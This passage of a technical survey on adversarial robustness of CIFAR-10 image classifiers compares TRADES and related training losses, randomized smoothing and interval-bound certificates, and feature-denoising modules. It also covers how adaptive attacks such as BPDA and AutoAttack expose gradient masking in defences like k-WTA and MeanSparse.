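| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | batch | 86.07 | 52.19 | 84.04 | 53.83 | 1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | stored | 87.38 | 51.93 | 85.48 | 53.80 | 1.87 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | batch | 86.73 | 49.03 | 84.50 | 51.18 | 2.15 |
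| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | batch | 86.97 | 53.26 | 85.87 | 54.22 | 0.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | stored | 87.62 | 53.14 | 86.43 | 54.39 | 1.25 |

TRADES is more robust than plain adversarial training in all six of Pang and colleagues' comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. They don't report the spread between repeated runs, but other groups also found TRADES more robust. Gowal's group gained one point by switching to TRADES when training with extra photographs, and in 2026 Gonçalves and colleagues reported an advantage of 1.2 points on a WRN-34-10 and 2.7 on a ResNet-18.

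The table also helps explain the original nine-point gap. Mądry's WRN-34-10 reaches 44.04%, while Pang's version, with the same weight decay but a shorter schedule and the best weights, reaches 48.72%. Raising the weight decay to 0.0005 increases this to 52.19%, and switching to TRADES increases it to 53.83%. The loss function therefore contributes 1.6 points of the 9.8-point improvement, less than half as much as the change in weight decay. The first step also includes other small differences between the two groups' code, so it does not measure early stopping alone.

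Using a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 makes little difference. Pang and colleagues also report five WRN-34-10 networks with TRADES at 0.031, and these networks' robust accuracies range from 0.3 points below to 0.8 points above those of the corresponding networks at 8/255.

At the higher weight decay, TRADES gains about as much robust accuracy as it loses in clean accuracy; the gain and loss always differ by at most 0.4 points. Its practical advantage is that β lets the developer choose the balance between robust and clean accuracy, which the plain adversarial loss does not.

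### Later losses of the same type

If a network misclassifies an unaltered training image, the TRADES penalty encourages it to give the same wrong answer under attack. MART, published in 2020, trains the network to give the attacked image its correct label. It also multiplies the divergence by 1 − p_y(x), so the penalty is largest where the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the example, this factor is 0.30 for network A and 0.45 for network B.

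RobustBench lists MART at 56.29% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 and extra photographs. Carmon's network reaches 59.53% with the same architecture, extra photographs and a TRADES-type loss. The training settings differ, however, and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that MART's default weight decay is 0.0002, the value that did poorly in Pang's experiments. The gap therefore doesn't prove that MART's loss is worse, but the leaderboard also provides no evidence that MART improves on TRADES.

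Decoupled KL (2024) rewrites the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a weighted squared difference between logits plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. It then modifies these parts, in particular by using averages over each class to make the weights less dependent on single images. The best test of it on the leaderboard is a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images, which reaches 67.73% robust and 92.16% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues reach 67.31% and 92.44% with the same architecture and number of images. The new loss raises robust accuracy by 0.42 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.28 points.

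Without additional data, Decoupled KL reaches 57.09% on a WRN-34-10, over three points above Pang's TRADES networks. Changes other than a better loss can also raise robust accuracy. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, reaches 56.17% on the same architecture.

ADV-COMP-SUM, the loss from Zhong's 2025 thesis, has a stronger theoretical basis than TRADES. The TRADES bound relates the smooth loss to actual errors when the learner may choose any function, whereas Zhong's bounds take into account the restricted set it really chooses from. Zhong claims that ADV-COMP-SUM significantly outperforms TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested. However, its lead under AutoAttack is only 0.72 points, and because the TRADES figure comes from another group's paper, small differences in training could explain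 some or all of that lead.

### When TRADES masks its own gradients

TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence that researchers abandoned because it masked gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, therefore checked whether TRADES does the same. They trained ResNet-18 networks at 8/255, mostly on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. These two networks had identical settings, including β = 3, and differed only in the random numbers used in training:

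| CIFAR-100 network | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the regular network on clean images and under PGD-10, but only half its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A developer who chose between them by PGD-10 would pick the less robust one. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reveals the problem.

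Li and colleagues counted a network as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, they found:

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 runs | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 |

The problem is therefore rare on CIFAR-10, but six runs without a case are too few to rule it out, since the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more common on CIFAR-100. With batches of 128, the size in the original TRADES code, all ten runs with β = 3 were unstable, as was one of the ten with β = 6. The usual CIFAR-10 networks with β = 6 show no sign of the problem, since their accuracy is only three to four points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

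Li and colleagues trace the masking to the way TRADES compares the network's predictions on original and altered images. The training attack alters images to push these predictions apart, and the weight updates pull them back together. The network can keep them close by making the attack's gradients useless. In some epochs, the unstable network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

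To detect masking during training, they use the loss gradient at PGD's final point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the permitted perturbations. A value near zero means that the attack has converged, and a sudden jump indicates masking. To correct it, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forces larger weight updates and moves the network out of the region where masking occurs. They also reject the weights from any epoch with a high value.

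On CIFAR-100 this reduced the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points of regular networks. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, so the fix improved robustness itself as well as making PGD accuracy a more reliable measure of it. AWP did not solve the problem. A larger β, larger batches or a lower learning rate makes the problem less likely, and some networks recovered without any intervention.

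## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and is it comparable with the other figures?

Randomized smoothing guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same under every change to an image up to a certain Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which varies by image. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifiers of 2019 were correct and had this guarantee on 63% of CIFAR-10's test images. At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the share is about 25%. Both figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound, so certified and attack-based figures should not be ranked together.

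### A vote among noisy copies

Smoothing turns an ordinary network f, the base classifier, into a new classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it as

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of the image's 3,072 values. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of 14. An attacker's change of length 0.5 is much smaller and hardly alters the collection of noisy images. The base classifier f needs to classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images too.

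Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The prediction of g then cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05. If f labels 98% of the noisy copies "cat" and 2% "dog", the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.51.

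The theorem holds for any f, including networks of any size or design. Two earlier proofs for the same kind of classifier gave smaller radii. *Position* (2025), a position paper on certified defences, still describes this type of smoothing certificate as the best-performing.

### Why the proof holds

Suppose there are only two classes and the base classifier f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies "cat". The attacker's change δ moves the centre of the noise. The proof considers the worst case, which is the classifier that loses the most "cat" votes after this move, among all those that start with the same p_A.

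That worst classifier splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels the side the attacker moves away from "cat". This "cat" region contains the points whose likelihood after the centre moves is lowest relative to their likelihood before, so any other region with the same starting share keeps more votes.

For a flat boundary the calculation is simple. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker's change brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer. The remaining share of "cat" votes is

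Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with 98% "cat" votes, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 52%, so the label survives.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a larger region, because for any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier fits these probabilities but has a smoothed prediction that changes. A real network may be much more robust than its certificate shows. For example, they construct a smoothed classifier that makes the same prediction for every input, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius around one of them.

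### Sampling, and what it costs

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to find the likely top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the network predicts that class. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that it is too high. They assume that all the remaining probability belongs to a single other class, which reduces the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and the image counts as uncertified.

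With σ = 0.25, the certified radius depends on the count as follows:

| "Cat" votes out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the unsampled copies. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius at 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. Sampling ten times as many copies raises the cap by only 0.6σ.

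The 0.1% risk applies to each image separately. Over 10,000 images it allows about ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is too little to affect any comparison here.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so certifying the whole test set takes about 42 hours. Labelling an image without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the image. At the same speed, 100 copies take about 0.015 seconds, but they still require 100 forward passes, while an adversarially trained network needs one. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

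A certificate protects against wrong labels but not against these abstentions, which an attacker can cause. A perturbation slightly smaller than R may reduce the correct label's share to just over half. The ideal classifier g would still answer correctly, but the sampled version would often abstain.

### Certified accuracy by radius

Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images with a ResNet-110 at four noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii, and the cap on the certified radius, 3.81σ.

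| Noise σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 3.81 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy, because it also obscures the object in the image. The zeros come from the cap on the radius and do not mean that an attack succeeds on every image.

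Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, kept the certificate and improved the base classifier. During training they attack the smoothed classifier, add noise to the resulting image and teach the network the correct label. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it prepares the network for attacked images without noise. They also tried pre-training on ImageNet and adding the unlabelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues had used. Certified accuracy on the full test set was:

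| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Salman and colleagues | 73 | 58 | 38 | 24 | 16 |
| The same, with pre-training and extra photographs | 81 | 63 | 37 | 25 | 16 |

Each entry in a row comes from the best classifier for that radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. Salman and colleagues chose theirs from a grid of up to 640 settings, which probably inflates the results a little. The gains over Cohen's group are far too large for this selection to explain. Extra data adds 8 points at a radius of 0.25 and makes almost no difference beyond 1.0.

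*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) removes the noise with an existing diffusion model and labels the result with an existing classifier, so no classifier has to be trained on noisy images. This method is known as diffusion-denoised smoothing. *Beyond Classification* (2025) explains that a diffusion model expects images of the form √α · (x + noise), where α depends on how far the noising process has gone. The defender picks the step at which this noise has variance σ², which gives α = 1/(1 + σ²), then scales the noisy image by √α, denoises it and classifies it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any f, here the denoiser and classifier together. Purification defences also use diffusion models, but without this vote and its proof.

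The 2022 paper claims better certified accuracy than any earlier defence on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 radii up to 0.5. Denoised images differ slightly from natural photographs, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the mismatch. At a radius of 1.25 on MNIST, this raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 89.8% to 92.0%.

Recent papers differ in how many images they use and how many noisy copies they make of each. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 copies each. A sample of 1,000 images gives a margin of error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence, so small differences from full-test-set results could be sampling error.

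*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) also uses 10,000 copies, but on the whole test set. With σ = 0.25 and a ResNet-110, plain smoothing certified 39.17% of images at a radius of 0.5, close to Cohen's 42%, while the paper's own variant certified 32.02%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 similar photographs, plain smoothing certified only 23.95%, a drop of about 15 points. Each certificate covers only the surroundings of one image, so the share of images certified can fall on new photographs.

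### From the ball to the 8/255 box

An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ limit if the ball is large enough to contain the whole box of permitted changes. The corners of the box are its farthest points, at a length of

√3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95, so this setting can't certify the box, which requires a radius of 1.74, for any image. Reaching that radius would require about four trillion copies, all with the same label, which would take 19 years per image on Cohen's graphics card. With 100,000 copies, σ must be at least 0.46. The lower bound on p_A must exceed 99.97% at σ = 0.5 and 95.9% at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 1.0 Cohen's classifier labels only 47% of unaltered images correctly.

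Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 therefore also holds at 8/255. It is 10% for Cohen's classifiers, 24% for Salman's and 25% with extra data. The conversion is stricter than necessary, because a ball of radius 1.74 includes changes that the box forbids, such as turning one pixel value from 0 to 255. No other conversion from the same vote shares can do better, because nothing beyond R can be certified from those shares and the corners of the box are at a distance of 1.74.

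The conversion reduces certified accuracy less at smaller limits. At 2/255 the required radius is 0.435, and Salman and colleagues report 68.2% certified and 86.2% clean accuracy for the best of their networks, including those trained with extra data.

Certificates for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, convert even less well to ℓ∞. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison has 29.2%. The corners of the 8/255 box are at an ℓ1 distance of 96, and a radius of 3.0 covers only a box in which each value changes by at most about a quarter of one level. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The guarantee applies to the real network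 only if the approximation's error is bounded, so the jump from 29.2% to 81.0% calls for caution.

### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic methods prove robustness by examining the network itself, without noise or any chance of error. One such method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks a range of possible values through the layers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) shows that a layer with weights W turns a range with centre x and half-width ε into one with centre W·x and half-width |W|·ε. For example, if a neuron multiplies two pixel values of 120 and 90 by 0.5 and −0.3, its centre is 33. If each pixel can change by up to 8 levels, the half-width is 6.4, so the output lies between 26.6 and 39.4. The image is certified if the correct logit's lowest possible value exceeds every other logit's highest possible value.

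The ranges are valid but often much too wide. Suppose two neurons each copy the same pixel value and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the neurons as independent and gives a range of −16 to 16. Such errors build up over the layers, so developers have to train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow. More exact verifiers split the problem into many cases, which can take exponentially long.

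*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares current methods at 8/255. Its own method, AD-CERT, combines IBP with training a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. CC-DIST also uses a teacher. The first row below is the five-layer RobustBench network, which dates from 2020.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 8/255 |
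|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 44.73 | 32.24 |
| IBP training alone | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CC-DIST | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, about 15 points above the converted smoothing result. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An image is therefore certified if the correct logit leads by more than 16/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which proposes CC-DIST, calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed state of the art at this limit.

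Among conventional networks, newer training methods have barely improved on well-tuned IBP. AD-CERT beats it by 0.56 points, and CC-DIST beats it by 0.24. AD-CERT scored 35.60% in a second comparison with the same settings, so its lead over CC-DIST is hardly larger than the difference between its own two results. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 65.08%, a little less than the 68.2% from smoothing, but its proof is deterministic.

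### Attacking a smoothed classifier

A certificate says nothing about images outside its radius, so attacks are still useful for finding out how robust a smoothed classifier really is. They need EOT, because the noise changes from one pass to the next. It also matters where the attacker takes the average. Cohen and colleagues suggested maximising the average loss over noisy copies, but found attacks of this kind ineffective. Salman and colleagues first average the probability of the correct class over m copies and then take the logarithm:

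−log( (1/m) Σᵢ F(x + δᵢ)_y ),

where F gives the base network's probabilities and the δᵢ are draws of the noise. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.01 on one copy and 0.9 on another. Lowering 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.3 but gains the attacker nothing, because that copy's vote was already lost. The loss on the averaged probability rises by only about 0.01, so the attack concentrates on the copy that still votes "cat".

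Salman and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with this loss on Cohen's CIFAR-10 classifiers. With one noisy copy per step, the attack was weaker than plain PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more copies, but improved little beyond 128. The accuracy curves under attack moved closer to the certified ones but stayed above them, as they must if the attack and the certificates are both sound. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers, so it has no accuracy figures under attack to compare with these.

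### Why one column cannot hold both

Melis and colleagues measured both the certified lower bound and the attacked upper bound for AD-CERT and for its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture. At 8/255 the results were:

| Network | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55 | about 0 | 41.99 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |

AD-CERT's true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.85 points, while the teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99%. AD-CERT ranks first on certified accuracy and the teacher ranks first under AutoAttack, but neither ranking proves which network is more robust. The teacher's certified accuracy of "about 0" is also a rough figure, because the verifier was tried on only the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and failed on all of them. A failed proof does not produce an adversarial image, and after ten failures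 the share of images that the verifier could certify may still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Comparing the two kinds of bound is conclusive only if one network's certified accuracy exceeds another's accuracy under attack, within the same threat model. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is above the AutoAttack results for feature scattering (36.64%) and adversarial interpolation (36.45%), so it is certainly more robust on the test set than both of these defences, whose claimed accuracies were over 60%. Similarly, Salman's classifiers have higher certified accuracies under the ℓ2 limit than Cohen's have under attack.

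No such proof exists for the leading WRN-94-16, whose 73.71% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. It is still very likely to be more robust than SortNet, because its true robust accuracy would be as low as SortNet's certified accuracy only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial images for a third of the test set.

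## Does denoising features inside the network help?

Feature denoising and related methods add a layer inside a network to weaken the disturbances an attack causes in the network's features. None of the methods described below has kept a gain on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack designed for it. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) and MeanSparse lost their apparent gains under such attacks. A3, a module from 2026, gains 1.4 to 3.4 points under AutoAttack, but its reported evaluation does not include an attack adapted to it.

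### Filtering the feature maps

A convolutional layer produces one feature map per channel. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the layer responds to some pattern at each position in the image. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the feature maps of ordinary and attacked photographs. The attacked photographs produced strong responses in regions without relevant content, even though their pixels had changed only slightly. Xie and colleagues call these responses noise, but they could demonstrate it only with examples because they found no fair way to measure it across networks.

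Their denoising block works in three steps:

1. A filter smooths the feature maps.
2. A 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately, sets how much of the smoothed result to use.
3. A residual connection adds this to the block's original input.

Suppose an attack causes a single false response of 9 in a region where all other values are 0. A filter that averages over 3×3 positions turns the 9 into 1. If the convolution leaves this average unchanged, the block adds it to the original 9 and outputs 10 at that position. In a region where a real object produces 9 everywhere, the average is also 9 and the block outputs 18. The false response is therefore just over half as strong as the real one after the block, although they were equal before it.

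The filter that worked best, non-local means, averages over the whole map instead of a small window:

y_i = (1/C) Σⱼ f(x_i, x_j) · x_j.

Here x_j is the list of channel values at position j, f(x_i, x_j) is the weight of position j in the new value for position i, and C scales the result. In the best version, f is the exponential of a learned similarity between the two positions and C is the sum of the weights. Transformers use the same calculation for self-attention.

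Xie and colleagues tested the block on ImageNet, always with adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 256 and counted as successful only if the network predicted one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to defend against than an attack that can succeed with any wrong class. On 50,000 images, adding four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The best earlier result under the 10-step attack was 27.9%, on a different network, so most of the improvement over earlier work did not come from the blocks.

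The blocks' own gain of about three points seems to come from the filtering. Blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no filter did worse than every version with a filter, and so did four ordinary residual blocks. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and training failed without the residual connection. With ordinary training, the blocks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

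The filters are differentiable, so PGD can attack through them directly. However, a differentiable network can still mask its gradients, and the evaluation predates AutoAttack. The gain also may not carry over to CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller. Xie and colleagues give no CIFAR-10 result, and their method is not among the 99 entries in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. Gonçalves and colleagues describe the denoising block in their 2026 paper but leave it out when they compare A3 with seven other plug-in methods on CIFAR-10.

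### k-Winners-Take-All: gradients that miss the jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to make the network's gradients useless to attackers. Most networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. k-WTA instead keeps only the k largest values in each layer, usually 10% or 20% of them.

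Consider a layer with the values 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and let k be 2. The next layer multiplies them by 1, 1, −1 and 0 and adds the results. An attacker raises the third value by 0.02:

| | Before | After | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output | 5, 3.01, 3.00, 1 | 5, 3.01, 3.02, 1 | 5.01 → 4.99 |
| k-WTA output | 5, 3.01, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 3.02, 0 | 8.01 → 1.98 |

The gradient predicts the change exactly with ReLU, but with k-WTA the gradient for the third value is zero before the change, because that value is switched off, so it does not reflect the large jump nearby. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input almost always alter the set of winners. Training still works because each weight update changes the winners for only a few training images, and the loss averages over many images.

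"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" argued that BPDA would fail against k-WTA because there was no known smooth approximation of it, and the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer. In the paper's own tests, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-WTA kept at least 50.7% accuracy under every attack, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU.

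In their results, the ReLU network kept 46.3% accuracy under PGD and 43.6% under the C&W attack, while the k-WTA network kept 51.4% under PGD and 64.4% under C&W. C&W was slightly stronger than PGD on the ReLU network but 13 points weaker on the k-WTA network, which already suggested that its search for adversarial examples was failing there.

An attacker can also do without a stand-in, because Square Attack's random search can detect the jumps that the gradient misses. Xiao and colleagues reported that black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they tried only a weak attack that transfers images from another network. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a k-WTA DenseNet-121 at 0.031 from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50%. One run of APGD with cross-entropy and 30 runs of Square Attack reduced it further to 7.40%, its best-known robust accuracy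 on RobustBench.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that used k-WTA and reduced its robust accuracy to 0.16%. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, the attack ran PGD for 400 steps and used averaging to estimate the gradient better. The 0.16% does not replace the 7.40%, which was measured on the DenseNet.

The 0.16% is far below what adversarial training achieves without k-WTA, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several other defences. Adding k-WTA prevented adversarial training from working, because the training depends on an attack that finds adversarial images. If the defence stops that attack from finding them, the network never learns to classify them correctly, and a better attack can then find them easily.

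### MeanSparse: a flat zone around the mean

MeanSparse also discards information inside the network, but it changes a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, place an operator before each activation function. For a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, it replaces a value a by

μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and leaves a unchanged otherwise.

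If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and α is 0.25, every value from 0.8 to 1.2 becomes 1.0, while 1.21 is unchanged. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the image, but an attacker can still exploit small shifts among them. The weights stay fixed, and measuring the means and standard deviations takes one pass over the training images, which took under two minutes for a WRN-70-16.

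Under AutoAttack at 8/255, MeanSparse raises the accuracy of Bartoldson's and Peng's networks, but RobustBench also lists results for APGD with BPDA. All figures are for the full test set:

| Base network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | APGD with BPDA, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Peng, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

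With BPDA, the two networks score 0.6 and 2.1 points below their originals. These results remove the evidence for a gain from MeanSparse, including the 75.28% that Amini and colleagues present as a new record. They do not prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because all of these figures are upper bounds.

BPDA is effective because the flat zone has a gradient of zero. Suppose the channel in the example has a value of 1.15, which the operator turns into 1.0. Raising the value by 0.06 would change the output to 1.21, but an attacker can't see this from the true gradient. BPDA replaces the operator with the identity function on the backward pass, so the attacker can find which direction raises the loss and push the value out of the zone. The identity is a close approximation because the operator never changes a value by more than α·σ.

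Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they respond with two tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. In one, setting α to 0.2 raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. But accuracy on the original network was already eight points higher under Square Attack than under APGD, so a gain under Square Attack is weak evidence of better worst-case accuracy.

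Their other test is an adaptive attack, which maximises

CE(f(x + δ), y) − λ Σᵢ ‖mᵢ ⊙ (zᵢ − zᵢ^δ)‖.

CE is the cross-entropy, zᵢ and zᵢ^δ are the inputs to the i-th MeanSparse operator before and after the change δ, and mᵢ selects the values that start in the flat zone. The penalty pushes the attack to change the other values instead. With 50 steps, the attack lowered accuracy to 53.56%, only slightly below the 53.89% under ordinary PGD and still two points above the 51.56% of the network without MeanSparse.

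This attack avoids the flat zones and does not restore the missing part of the cross-entropy's gradient, whereas BPDA pushes values across the zones' edges. The attack's small effect therefore does not contradict the BPDA results, and the ResNet-18 would need its own BPDA test. The paper's ℓ2 result, in which MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy from 84.97% to 87.28%, would also need one, because the operator has the same flat zones under either perturbation limit.

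### Modules that reweight channels

Other modules learn during adversarial training to scale features up or down. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) and CIFS, both from 2021, identify channels that respond to an attack and suppress them separately for each image. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), from 2023, splits features into robust and non-robust, then corrects the non-robust ones with a small additional network because they may still contain useful information.

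Gonçalves and colleagues designed A3 (Activation Amplification and Attenuation) with the failure of k-WTA in mind, and replaced the abrupt choice of the largest values with a smooth mask. For each image, A3 adds up the absolute values in all channels to get s₁ and those in the masked channels to get s₂. It then computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

and multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 300, f is 0.83, so the masked channels shrink to 17% of their size and the others to 83%. During training, a second version of the features goes through the opposite operation, which amplifies them. An additional loss penalises the network when the attenuated features of an attacked image give a higher cross-entropy than the amplified ones.

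They tested these modules on a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, each with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. The table gives the lowest and highest change in robust accuracy across the six combinations, in points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Module | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | −1.0 to +0.9 | −0.2 to +2.0 | −2.1 to −0.9 |
| CIFS | 0.0 to +2.2 | 0.0 to +0.9 | −1.8 to −0.6 |
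| FSR | +0.1 to +2.3 | +0.2 to +1.1 | +0.3 to +1.6 |
| A3 | +3.5 to +9.5 | +2.6 to +4.1 | +1.4 to +3.4 |

CAS and CIFS lower AutoAttack accuracy in all six combinations, so there is no gain to check with an adaptive attack. FSR and A3 always raise it. The figures for CAS, CIFS and FSR come from a competing group, Gonçalves and colleagues, though they used the original code and recommended settings.

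The comparison includes no attack designed for any of the modules. A3 passed Gonçalves and colleagues' general checks for gradient masking, but these checks do not rule it out. More PGD steps and a larger perturbation limit strengthened the attack, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks.

The mask is one possible source of gradient masking. Its formula simplifies to a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v/0.1)), where v is a learned score plus random noise. At v = 1 the mask is 0.99995 and its slope is only 0.0005, so an attack gets almost no information about how to change the mask. An adapted attack could use a gentler sigmoid on the backward pass. If the network also draws the noise at test time, the attack would need EOT as well.

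Further results for the ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training help to separate the effect of the module from that of its training:

| Network | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| With A3, switched off for the test | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| With A3, abrupt mask | 52.23 | 51.28 | 46.83 |
| With A3, f = s₂/s₁ | 51.95 | 51.22 | 46.85 |
| With A3 as published | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

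Turning A3 on at test time adds 7.1 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. The choice of mask and formula also matters far more under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. Both results are consistent with the module mainly making PGD's search harder, and an attack adapted to the module might well remove the 0.56-point gain.

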